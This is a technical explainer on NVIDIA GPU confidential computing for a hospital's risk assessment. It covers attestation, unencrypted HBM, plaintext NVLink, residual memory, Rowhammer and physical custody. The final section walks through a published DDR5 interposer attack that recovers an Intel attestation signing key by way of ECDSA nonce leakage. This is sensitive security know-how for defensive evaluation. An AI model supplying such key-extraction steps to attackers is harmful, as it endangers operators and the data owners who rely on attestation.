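# What GPU trusted execution does not protect: unencrypted memory, denial of service, side channels and application bugs

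## How a GPU trusted execution environment works and what it promises

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is working on them. Encryption has long protected files on disk and traffic on a network, but a processor normally needs plaintext to compute on, and whoever controls an ordinary rented server can read that plaintext from its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Intel and AMD offer TEEs on their server processors. NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) run many of the largest AI models, added a TEE to its Hopper H100 and released the feature for early access in July 2023. Its newer Blackwell GPUs also have it.

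GPU confidential computing extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) from a virtual machine on the CPU to the GPU. It lets a customer run an AI workload on someone else's server while hiding data and code from the server's operator. How much it hides, and from whom, depends on the threat.

### Three parties and what each wants hidden

Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a language model and gets summaries back. A software company owns the model and runs it on an eight-GPU server rented from a hosting operator. The operator controls the physical machine and its host software, most importantly the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them.

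The hospital wants the notes and summaries hidden from the operator, and it would like some assurance about what the software company does with them. The software company wants its model weights hidden from the operator, since anybody with a copy could run the model without paying. The operator worries that a customer with direct access to a GPU might damage it or bring down the host. According to the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU needs no special hooks into the hypervisor, and NVIDIA works with cloud providers to ensure that a malicious customer cannot leave a card unusable for the next customer.

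The TEE isolates the virtual machine from the host, which gives the hospital hardware protection against the operator. It doesn't protect the notes from the software company, whose code runs inside the virtual machine and handles them in plaintext. For that, the hospital can only check which code is running and rely on whatever review of the code it or someone it trusts has done.

Large companies already use this arrangement. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla announced in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (June 2026) that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, would also run on Google's servers, using Intel CPUs and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Apple is the software company here, and Google is the hosting operator. The two companies built an open-source host stack for this, so outsiders can inspect it.

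### The path of one prompt

The software company's program runs on the rented server in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Circuitry in the CPU's memory controller encrypts each CVM's data with a separate temporary key before sending them to the memory chips. NVIDIA's GPU mode requires a CVM, and the CVM and its GPUs together form the enclave.

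With a single GPU, one patient note travels as follows.

1. The hospital's client program encrypts the note so that only the CVM can decrypt it. Google publishes open-source tools for this step, which Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, describe: the client opens an encrypted session that ends inside the TEE, after checking that the server there runs an authorized workload.
2. The serving software in the CVM decrypts the note and keeps it in the CVM's private memory, which the host cannot read.
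3. The GPU cannot read that private memory either. NVIDIA's software in the CVM therefore encrypts the note again, using the AES-GCM cipher with a 256-bit key that it shares with the GPU, and copies the result into the bounce buffer, a piece of shared memory that lies open to the host.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard bus between a CPU and its add-in cards. It checks the data and decrypts them into the compute protected region (CPR), the part of GPU memory that the GPU closes to the host in confidential mode.
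5. The GPU's cores run the model on the plaintext.
6. A copy engine encrypts the output and writes it to the bounce buffer. The CVM copies the ciphertext into its private memory and decrypts it there, and the serving software encrypts the summary for the hospital.

AES-GCM uses a 96-bit initialization vector along with the key. Both ends advance the vector with every message, so the same message sent twice produces different ciphertexts, and a recorded message fails to decrypt if it is sent again. The sender also attaches an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and every bit of the ciphertext. The receiver computes its own tag and raises an error if the two differ.

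Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the machinery behind these steps in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Because NVIDIA publishes few specifications, the group, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, instrumented the company's open-source drivers on an H100 server and compared the results with its patents. They found 32 keys for the copy engines alone. Each of the eight engines has one key per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system. They also report that in step 5, once a compute core has accessed the CPR, the hardware blocks it from accessing any memory outside the CPR, so a program on the GPU cannot write patient data where the host could read them.

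The CPR lies in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the GPU's main memory, a set of stacked chips in the same package as the processor. The GPU does not encrypt this memory, so the notes and the weights stay there in plaintext for as long as the model needs them. When all eight GPUs are in use, data also cross NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not.

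Newer hardware can work without the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a method that encrypts the PCIe link itself and lets the GPU access the CVM's memory directly. It requires a Blackwell GPU, a compatible CPU, suitable firmware and drivers, and support in any PCIe switch between the GPU and CPU.

This encryption reduces speed somewhat. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) puts the H100's transfer rate with the CPU at roughly 4 gigabytes per second, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. Work that does a lot of computation on little input slows down very little, and this includes most language model work. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a 2026 NVIDIA benchmark, reports that a 397-billion-parameter model on a Blackwell Ultra server lost 1.0 to 7.5 percent of its throughput in confidential mode, depending on load and prompt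 length. Speed is therefore seldom a reason to leave the mode off for the hospital's service.

### Start-up: firmware, keys, attestation, secrets

The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the operator may also flash the card's firmware, move GPUs between virtual machines or remove them from the server. The start-up sequence lets the CVM find out whether any of this has happened, which it must do before it handles a secret.

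A change of mode takes effect only after a reset. Nertney explains that during the reset the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has wiped it, so nobody can read an earlier customer's data. The card then boots in stages, each running only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. Gu and colleagues give the order on the H100 as an external security controller (where the board has one), the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, which manages the card, and finally a processor named SEC2. Their evidence suggests that SEC2 sets up the CPR and produces the reports by which the GPU identifies itself. They could not observe some of the hand-over because it happens inside the chip.

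With confidential mode on, a firewall blocks the host from the CPR and from most of the registers that control the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested the register restrictions by acting as the operator and reading the entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, once with the mode off and once with it on. With the mode off, 7.94 percent of the fields returned values. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, and 1,042 fields, about 0.02 percent, still returned values. Some registers must stay open so that the operator can manage the card. NVIDIA has not documented what these 1,042 fields contain, and the researchers, who could not say whether any of them matters, asked the company to explain.

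Next, as the CVM starts, its NVIDIA driver and the GPU run a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two ends agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Every key that protects traffic between the CVM and the GPU derives from that secret. The exchange does not by itself prove who is at the other end, so a malicious host could put its own endpoint there.

Attestation supplies the proof. It is a signed report that lets a remote party check which hardware, firmware and software are running. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each GPU at the factory and, according to Nertney, destroys all copies. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive a second key, with which it signs reports. The check then runs in this order:

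1. The verifier sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
2. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and 64 records, each with a hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
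4. It compares every record with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and that card firmware. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
5. If everything agrees, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and only then will it run programs.

The verifier can be a service that NVIDIA runs or a program inside the CVM. The local program suits sites without an internet connection, but Nertney notes that it risks using stale revocation data. With the remote service, the customer still applies its own policy to the result and makes the final decision.

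So the hospital and the software company trust NVIDIA and the CPU maker instead of the operator. The trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, includes NVIDIA's chips, firmware and certificate services, the CPU and its firmware, and the CVM. Most of NVIDIA's part is closed, so neither customer can inspect it. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the CVM has effectively broken the GPU's protection, because the CVM holds the data before they reach the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU.

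The software company can store its weights encrypted on the operator's disks and keep the decryption key with a separate key service, which releases it only after the CVM and the GPU pass a check together. NVIDIA's remote service can verify the CVM and GPU reports as one bundle. The hospital's client should make an equivalent check before it sends a note. Lugani and Narjala report that some Google Cloud customers can now have Intel's verification service do the checking, so they don't have to rely on the hosting operator to vouch for its own server. A passing report shows the hospital that the CVM started from a particular software image, but a person has to examine the source code to establish whether that image treats patient notes properly.

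NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. Passing this check does not prove that the same machine later does the work. The hypervisor cannot reach the keys, which disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

### What NVIDIA promises and what it leaves out

Nertney and Mandakolathur state three goals. The host should not be able to read application code or data in the virtual machine, it should not be able to alter them, and the system should protect against what they call basic physical attacks. Their example of such an attack uses a bus interposer, a device inserted between a chip and its memory or bus to record or alter traffic. An attacker should learn nothing by using one on PCIe or on DDR, the CPU's main memory.

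| Threat | In scope? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Yes | Isolation of the CVM, firewall around the CPR |
| Basic physical attacks | Yes | Encryption on PCIe, the CPU's memory encryption |
| Software rollback (a return to older, weaker versions) | Yes | Version checks during attestation |
| Cryptographic attacks | Yes | 256-bit AES-GCM, changing initialization vectors, replacement of keys |
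| Data rollback and replay | Yes | Message counters at both ends |
| Sophisticated physical attacks | No | None promised |
| Denial of service | No | None promised |

Denial of service means stopping, delaying or degrading a workload without reading or altering its data. The white paper gives the examples of an operator cutting the CVM's network connection or the GPU's power, and NVIDIA concedes that software cannot prevent either.

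The distinction between basic and sophisticated physical attacks matters more to the hospital, but the white paper clarifies it only with the interposer example. Gu and colleagues count attacks such as opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or the HBM as sophisticated, and they consider them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The third goal also covers the encryption of DDR memory, which Intel and AMD design, so a weakness there undermines NVIDIA's promise too and can even let an attacker forge an attestation.

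A side channel leaks information through timing, sizes, access patterns or power rather than through the data themselves. The white paper does not discuss how long an answer takes or how large the encrypted messages are. Its section on side-channel attacks covers a debugging port and the management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians service the server. In confidential mode the GPU closes the port and limits the controller to basic health readings. It also switches off its performance counters, because an observer could infer from them what the GPU is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, so a verifier should refuse a GPU in that mode for real patient data.

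Neither list includes faulty applications. If the software company's server writes each prompt to an unencrypted log on the operator's disk, the operator can read the notes even if every mechanism described above works correctly.

These are design goals, and the notice at the end of the white paper rules out any warranty or contractual obligation. A hospital that needs an enforceable commitment will have to get it from the software company or the hosting operator.

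### Comparable modes on other accelerators

NVIDIA is no longer the only company offering this kind of protection. AMD launched its Instinct MI455X GPU on 23 July 2026 and says it has a TEE that covers traffic to and from the CPU, a hardware root of trust against untrusted firmware, and optional AES-256-GCM encryption between GPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a hardened platform, with properties comparable to a TEE, for Google's own AI chips from the sixth generation (Trillium) on. Google built the platform for its own service, so the company that hosts the data also designed the protection.

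The same holds for AWS, which takes a different approach. It relies on the Nitro System, its own combination of hardware and hypervisor, and states that this gives its staff no way to access a customer's virtual machine or the data that customers send to a GPU. Customers can attest the software they run there, and the service terms include the controls that keep staff out, which is more than NVIDIA's white paper offers. But customers whose main worry is AWS itself would be relying on a system that AWS designed.

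### The order of the checks

Whoever approves the hospital's use of the service can start with the hardware and work towards the application. The first concern is the plaintext in HBM, because no software setting changes it. The second is whether the attested server is the one that processes the notes, because otherwise nothing learned about the enclave applies to them. The hospital then needs a plan for an operator that stops or delays the service. After that, it can consider what the operator can observe from outside the enclave and what other customers or people on the network can learn from timing, since these leaks remain even when everything works as designed. Bugs in the software company's code come next. The last check is for prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. That text can arrive inside a patient note that the hospital itself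 sent.

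## Judging the risk to unencrypted GPU memory

The plaintext in an H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of the model weights, the patient notes in progress and the KV cache, which is the model's stored working data on text it has already read. The weights stay there as long as the service runs, possibly for months, while a note stays until the GPU has finished with it and reuses the space. Since the firewall keeps the hosting operator's software out, the remaining risk comes from physical attacks on the card, data left in memory after the job, and errors an attacker induces in the memory cells.

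### An inventory by GPU generation

GPUs of every generation compute on plaintext, so their registers and on-chip caches hold plaintext. The generations differ in how they handle data that leaves the processor die for the memory beside it or for another GPU.

| Hardware | GPU memory | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), one GPU per CVM | Plaintext HBM | None |
| Hopper, eight GPUs in one CVM | Plaintext HBM | Plaintext NVLink |
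| Blackwell B200 and B300 servers | HBM, no documented encryption | Encrypted NVLink |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, one GPU per CVM | Encrypted external memory | None |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (a rack of 72 GPUs) | HBM4, no documented encryption | Encrypted NVLink |

All of these configurations encrypt PCIe traffic.

On Blackwell, NVLink encryption depends on the driver version. In August 2025 the software allowed only one B200 per CVM, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025), although a white paper from the same month already described an encrypted eight-GPU mode. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that NVLink did not show up in a CVM with eight GPUs. Someone replied that a later release would include the feature, and a user then confirmed full NVLink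 encryption on eight B200s with driver 590. NVIDIA now lists it as a feature of both the B200 and B300 servers. A hospital that chooses Blackwell for NVLink encryption should ask for the driver version as well as the GPU model, and check both in the attestation report.

### Conflicting statements about HBM on newer GPUs

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell's B100 introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink. The ETH Zurich group measured the speed of language models on H100s rented from Microsoft, but they didn't test a B100 because no cloud provider offered one in confidential mode at the time. They cite no source for the statement about HBM.

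NVIDIA's own documents support them on NVLink but not on HBM. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur never mention HBM encryption. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month are more informative because they describe several products side by side. In the entry for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, NVIDIA states that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The B200 entry is otherwise worded almost identically but lacks this statement.

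NVIDIA seems to encrypt memory traffic that leaves the processor's package and keep the rest in plaintext. On the RTX PRO 6000, the memory chips sit around the processor on the circuit board, so data crosses wiring that a person with the right tools could reach. On the B200, the memory is inside the package.

Speed measurements are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to make the B100 noticeably slower in confidential mode than the H100, on which they had measured a loss of 4.4 to 7.5 percent. In NVIDIA's later Blackwell Ultra benchmark, the loss was at most 7.5 percent, with no sign of the extra slowdown. The two tests used different models and software, so comparing them can't settle the question.

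The documents also don't specify whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its GPU memory. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes a TEE that spans a whole rack and encrypts PCIe traffic, NVLink between GPUs, and NVLink-C2C, the direct link between CPU and GPU. It does not list HBM4, Rubin's memory, among the things encrypted. NVIDIA's current product page states that the rack protects GPU memory but gives no method, so the protection could be encryption or a firewall. VentureBeat reported that Rubin "encrypts every bus", which a reader could easily take to include the wires to the HBM, but the article gives no specifics about HBM.

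None of these documents shows that any NVIDIA GPU encrypts HBM. A customer should assume that data in HBM is plaintext on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing for the exact model.

On Rubin, the software company also has to account for memory outside the GPU. The CPU and GPU share one address space, so a program can treat the CPU's main memory and the HBM4 as a single pool and move a KV cache between them. The CPU memory sits on replaceable modules, and NVIDIA's list of encrypted paths also omits it. It is probably encrypted, because NVIDIA states that the CPU supports confidential computing and the Intel and AMD versions encrypt main memory, but this needs confirming. NVIDIA also offers a storage tier for KV caches that are kept after they leave the GPU. If the service uses it, patient text in some form is stored outside the GPU, and the software company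 should be able to explain who encrypts it and who holds the key.

### Why NVIDIA relies on access control

NVIDIA leaves HBM unencrypted and relies on the firewall around the compute protected region (CPR) and on limits to what data the GPU's own engines can move out of it. In single-GPU mode, the firewall also blocks reads by other GPUs over NVLink. With these protections in place, encrypting HBM would help only against someone who reads the memory chips or their wires directly.

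The approach comes from film playback. Earlier NVIDIA GPUs had a protected memory region for decoded video frames, and only the display hardware could send its contents out. NVIDIA engineers adapted this into a partial confidential mode for the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. Late in the H100's development, they asked for the hardware needed for a full mode.

Encryption would also have to keep up with the memory's bandwidth. NVIDIA gives HBM bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) on Blackwell and up to 22 TB/s on Rubin. PCIe carries 256 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in both directions combined, so HBM is about 31 times as fast on Blackwell and up to about 86 times as fast on Rubin. On the H100, HBM is about 26 times as fast as PCIe, at about 3.35 TB/s against 128 GB/s.

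AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Blackwell's 8 TB/s comes to 500 billion blocks per second. A circuit that processes one block per clock cycle at 2 GHz handles 2 billion per second, so Blackwell would need about 250 of them working at full speed, and Rubin would need nearly 700. For comparison, each processor in one of the Intel servers that Chrapek and colleagues tested can move about 0.3 TB/s to and from its main memory. On that server, confidential mode reduced throughput by 3 to 7 percent compared with an ordinary virtual machine, and they identified memory encryption as a major cause.

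To detect changes to the data as well, the GPU would need an authentication tag for each small piece of memory. With an 8-byte tag for every 64-byte line, the tags would take up about 8.9 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory and leave 71.1 GB for the model. Reading a tag with every line would also use a ninth of the memory bandwidth. On Blackwell, that ninth is about 0.9 TB/s, more than three times the capacity of the PCIe link.

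In a replay attack, the attacker puts back old data together with its valid old tag. Preventing this requires counters and a tree of additional tags. Yang and Jog note in *LÆGIS*, a design for faster confidential GPUs presented in 2026, that Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE that isolates single programs, reserves a quarter of its protected memory for such counters and tags. The same fraction would be 20 GB on an H100 and 72 GB on a Rubin GPU.

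These overheads don't rule encryption out. A GPU could skip the tags and use a mode such as AES-XTS, which Intel's TDX uses for main memory and which produces ciphertext no longer than the plaintext. That would protect the data from an attacker who only eavesdrops. NVIDIA already encrypts external memory on one Blackwell card and NVLink on others. Its decision not to encrypt HBM therefore rests mostly on the judgment that the package itself is protection enough.

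That judgment is widespread. Yang and Jog trace it to Graviton, a 2018 research design for a GPU TEE, and list later designs that adopt it. Their own design also depends on it. It speeds up data transfers by keeping the initialization vectors for encrypted pages in plaintext in HBM, and in simulation it ran 2.22 times as fast on average as the existing method. A practical way to read or alter HBM would undermine these designs as well as NVIDIA's.

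### What it would take to read HBM

An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. The stacks sit beside the GPU die on a silicon interposer, the base layer that wires them together. The data wires between GPU and memory stay inside the package and never reach its pins. Someone who wants to read them faces several problems, roughly in this order.

1. The attacker must take off the cooler and open the package without cracking a die or breaking its connections.
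2. The wires are microscopically narrow and lie largely underneath the dies. Each stack has 1,024 data wires in the generation that Blackwell uses, and a B200 has eight stacks. At 8 TB/s every wire carries nearly 8 gigabits per second, and touching a wire with a probe can disturb a signal that fast.
3. The GPU must still work afterwards. It has to start, pass its own checks and shed its heat with the probes in place. In NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra benchmark the power limit was 1,100 watts per GPU.
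4. The captured signals have to make sense. The memory standard divides each stack into 32 sections with 32 data wires apiece, so a tap on one section would need far fewer than 1,024 wires. It would also see only one part in 256 of a B200's memory, and the GPU scatters neighbouring addresses across the sections.

If the attacker opens the package after the job has ended, the notes and weights will be gone. Opening it during the job means working on a hot, powered chip, and the customer would notice if it failed. An attacker would more plausibly modify the GPU beforehand, return it to service and wait for a valuable customer. Attestation would probably not expose this, because the signed report contains hashes of firmware and settings, which a physical modification does not change.

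Gu and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope for similar reasons, and according to Yang and Jog, NVIDIA treats attacks on HBM as hypothetical. These assessments are based on how the package is built. They include no measured attempt at an attack and no estimate of its cost, so a hospital cannot enter a cost figure in its risk assessment.

A risk assessment can compare an attack on unencrypted GPU memory with easier attacks. CPU memory modules are removable, so an attacker can fit a bus interposer between a module and its socket without opening any chip. Tapping NVLink on an eight-GPU server falls between the two in difficulty. NVLink signals leave the GPU packages and cross connectors and a circuit board on the way to the switch chips, so an attacker could tap them without opening a chip, but would need equipment that can follow a very fast proprietary link.

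### Plaintext NVLink on eight-GPU Hopper servers

According to NVIDIA's documentation for Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVLink and its switches normally lie outside the trust boundary. Copy engines therefore have to encrypt data on the sending GPU and decrypt it on the receiving one, which slows some workloads down. Protected PCIe puts NVLink inside the trust boundary and lets data travel over it unencrypted. NVIDIA gives performance as the reason in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*.

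The exposure is to physical attacks, since software attacks by the operator remain blocked. All eight GPUs and the four switches belong to a single CVM, so no other customer shares the links, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* agreed that a physical attack could compromise NVLink data, but added that NVLink is proprietary and that analyzers for it are probably harder to obtain than those for PCIe. This is a weaker defence than encryption because customers can't check who owns such equipment.

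The data a tap would capture depends on how the software company has split the model. Commonly, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results over NVLink. The weights would seldom cross NVLink because they reach the GPUs encrypted over PCIe. The partial results are derived from the patient notes, and working back from them towards the text is much more feasible if the model's weights are public or the attacker has stolen a copy.

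The alternatives on Hopper are limited. A model that fits on one H100 can run in single-GPU mode, with no NVLink traffic. Larger models can run across several single-GPU CVMs that exchange data through their CPUs, but this is too slow for most ways of splitting a large model. Chrapek and colleagues report a maximum of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without confidential mode.

The eight-GPU mode also has a weakness on the PCIe side. NVIDIA warns in its August 2025 release notes that this mode cannot replace its encryption keys while it runs, so an attacker can collect a large amount of ciphertext under one key. The remedy is to shut down the CVM and start a new one, which a service that runs on Hopper for months should do on a schedule.

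For most buyers, renting Blackwell servers with NVLink encryption turned on is simpler. If only Hopper is available, the hospital should treat the server's circuit board as part of what it has to protect.

### Data left in memory

The GPU clears memory at two points, when a program frees it and when the GPU resets.

When the driver in the CVM frees memory pages, it signs commands to overwrite them and sends the commands to SEC2, the GPU's security processor, which checks the signature before running them. Gu and colleagues found that the driver does not encrypt these commands, so the operator can see when pages are being overwritten. They also found that nothing protects the signal SEC2 sends when it finishes, so the operator could tamper with it. They recommend stronger protection for the channel between the driver and SEC2.

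The consequences look modest. If a false signal led the driver to reuse a page too early, the page would still be in the CPR and belong to the same CVM, where the operator could not reach it. But one hospital's data could remain in memory that the software then used for another hospital's request. The software company can guard against this by having its server overwrite buffers that hold patient text before reusing them.

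The wipe at reset protects the hospital's data from the next customer. The operator cannot avoid the wipe by unloading the driver and loading another, because once a session has ended, the GPU accepts no new one until it has been reset and wiped.

DRAM cells keep their charge for a short time after the power is cut, usually seconds at room temperature and longer when cold. An attacker can therefore chill an ordinary memory module, move it to another machine and read it there. HBM cannot be moved this way because it is fixed in the package beside the GPU, whose signed firmware wipes the memory before anyone can use it. To bypass the firmware, the attacker would again have to open the package and read the stacks directly before the charge fades.

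A GPU that has crashed but still has power does not wipe its memory, though. A hospital can reasonably ask for a contract term requiring the operator to reset a failed GPU promptly, and always before sending it away for repair.

### Bit flips

The attacks described so far aim to read data. An attacker may also try to change data, and can sometimes do so with software alone. Memory cells store bits as small electric charges. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program activates one row of cells so often in quick succession that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and changes a bit there. The attacker doesn't need access to the neighbouring rows, only the ability to run code that repeatedly activates a row next to them.

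One flipped bit can badly damage a language model. Models often store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which five bits hold the exponent. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 flips, the weight becomes 32,768. A flip in a page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory, can be worse because it may direct a program to someone else's memory.

The evidence for GPUs so far concerns the memory used on workstation and consumer cards. Yang and Jog report that the GPUHammer attack flipped bits on a discrete graphics card with GDDR6 memory. They found no publicly known attack of this type on the HBM of server GPUs such as the A100 and H100. They add that GPUHammer itself discusses how newer refresh methods and error correction in HBM, together with NVIDIA's confidential mode, reduce the opportunity for such attacks. Yang and Jog have an interest in this conclusion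 because their design needs HBM to be trustworthy. HBM is also DRAM, with the same kind of cells, so the lack of a public attack does not show that one is impossible. Before signing a contract, a customer should check NVIDIA's current security bulletins for the exact model and its memory type.

Error correction (ECC) helps protect against flipped bits by storing extra check bits, which typically let the GPU correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two. More flips in the same word can get past ECC. It is designed for accidental errors, and an attacker who could write to the memory directly could also write matching check bits. ECC still helps against Rowhammer because the attacker has little control over which bits flip, and a run of corrected errors can alert whoever monitors the GPU. On cards where ECC is optional, the hospital should require it.

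Encryption is a poor substitute for ECC. NVIDIA says the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its external memory but does not mention tags that would reveal a change. Depending on the encryption mode, a flipped ciphertext bit either flips one bit of the decrypted data or scrambles a 16-byte block. Without such tags, the GPU would keep computing with the wrong data unless ECC caught the error first.

Confidential mode reduces the risk mainly because the operator gives a whole GPU to one CVM. Chrapek and colleagues note that the mode excludes NVIDIA's feature for splitting one GPU into several isolated instances. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, it also excludes the Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run on a GPU at once, though NVIDIA says it might enable that later. As long as these restrictions hold, another customer cannot run hammering code on the GPU that processes the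 hospital's notes.

The remaining attacker would have to be inside the CVM. A service that accepts only text gives its users no direct control over which memory rows the GPU activates. Customers do gain that control if the software company lets them upload their own GPU code, for instance to fine-tune a model, so the company should run such code in a separate CVM on a separate GPU.

### When to insist on physical custody

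Physical custody means that the customer, or somebody it trusts more than the hosting operator, controls who can touch the server from its delivery to its disposal. It is expensive, and it gives up much of the advantage of renting. For plaintext in GPU memory, a workable rule is to insist on it if both of the following are true:

- Someone who could get at the server, or could force the operator to give access, has a reason to spend laboratory-level effort on its contents.
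- A single success would be more than the customer can accept.

The first condition becomes much easier to meet if plaintext also crosses wiring outside a chip package, as it does on eight-GPU Hopper servers. The attacker then needs specialist electronics skills and equipment, but not a chip laboratory.

For the hospital on Blackwell with encrypted NVLink, the answer under this rule is usually no. At any moment the HBM holds only the notes in progress and whatever the software has cached. Opening the GPU package to get that fraction of the notes is hard, and a dishonest operator would look for a software bug first. On Hopper with eight GPUs, the hospital should change the hardware, use one GPU per CVM, or demand control over physical access. If a government is interested in the patients and can compel the operator, the hospital should want the server under its own control, whichever GPU it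 contains.

The software company's position is different if its weights are secret, because they sit in HBM for the whole life of the service and one stolen copy is a permanent loss. VentureBeat cites research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, which estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and could soon reach a billion dollars for one run. A rival state could afford to buy the same GPUs and ruin dozens of them for practice before modifying the ones it wants to use. Splitting the model over eight GPUs makes the attack more expensive, because the attacker has to read all eight packages, but weights of that value still belong on machines in the company's own custody. If the company uses an open model that anyone can download, the weights aren't secret and only the notes need protection.

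A customer can control a server's software without controlling physical access to it. NVIDIA offers a bare-metal version of confidential computing, in which the model's owner runs and verifies dedicated machines without a virtual machine, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. The owner administers the server, but the provider's employees may still have physical access to it.

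A customer without full custody of the server can still ask for locked cages, cameras, seals on the server and a rule that nobody works on it alone. Each GPU also has its own identity certificate, so the hospital's or the software company's verifier can log which GPUs it checks and detect when one disappears for two weeks and then returns. An attacker would probably have to modify the GPU before the job starts, so the GPU's history matters at least as much as the cameras during the job. A customer with a strong reason for concern can ask for new GPUs reserved for its use and reject any that return from an unexplained absence.

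Most of these measures work against intruders and individual employees. If the customer fears the operator itself, the operator's locks and cameras do not help, and the server must be in a building the operator does not control.

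## Checking that the attested server is the one doing the work

Restricting physical access to a server protects attestation as well as the memory inside the GPU. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with brief access to a server's ordinary memory slots can steal the CPU's attestation key. With that key, an unprotected machine can pass every check a remote customer normally makes, including the checks on the GPU.

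### The GPU relies on the CPU's report

Anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine (CVM) also breaks the GPU's protection, because the notes pass through the CVM in plaintext on their way to the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore say the GPU mode inherits the CPU's threat model. *C8s* (2026), a paper on a confidential version of Kubernetes (a system for managing software containers), calls the CPU the trust anchor of the pair.

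A remote customer checks two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on a server with Intel's TDX, the CPU's report covers the software in the CVM and the GPU's report covers the card. The GPU's report does not identify the CVM that uses the card.

The hospital can link the GPU's report to the GPU doing the work only indirectly, through the CPU's report. If the CPU's report is genuine, the hospital knows which software the CVM runs. That software has checked the GPU and exchanged keys with it, so the hospital can infer that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work. If the CPU's report is false, the inference fails, and the GPU's report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

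### Recovering a signing key from memory traffic

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how to produce a false CPU report using a bus interposer for DDR5 memory modules. The setup cost under $1,000, with second-hand parts, an outdated logic analyzer, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate for such a setup was around $170,000.

TDX encrypts this traffic with AES-XTS, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same key, data and physical address. Someone who records the bus traffic cannot decrypt it directly, but can see when a value at an address repeats. If a location only ever holds "yes" or "no", it has only two possible ciphertexts under a given key, and learning what one of them means reveals the other.

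The researchers aimed this attack at a small Intel program used to attest Intel's CPUs. Reports for both TDX and the older SGX depend on this program, which runs inside SGX and holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate.

1. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, which is 16 channels of DDR5, and the equipment could record only one channel. The researchers worked out how addresses map to modules and modified the operating system's kernel so that the relevant data landed on that channel.
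2. They flushed the CPU's caches, which forced the data out onto the bus, and controlled the program's execution closely enough to match each recording to a step in it.
3. They recorded the traffic while the program produced one signature.
4. From that recording they computed the PCK.

Step 4 works because of how the signature scheme, ECDSA, uses a one-time secret. For each signature the program picks a random number k and multiplies a fixed public point on an elliptic curve by it. The signature consists of two numbers. The first, r, comes from the resulting point, and the second is

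s = k⁻¹ · (h + r · d) mod n

where d is the private key, h is a hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. An attacker can see r, s and h. Anyone who also learns k can solve for the private key:

d = r⁻¹ · (s · k − h) mod n

To multiply by k quickly, the program computes a small table of multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, fetching one table entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 fetches. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts, and whenever the program fetched an entry, they looked up its ciphertext and learned the next few bits of k.

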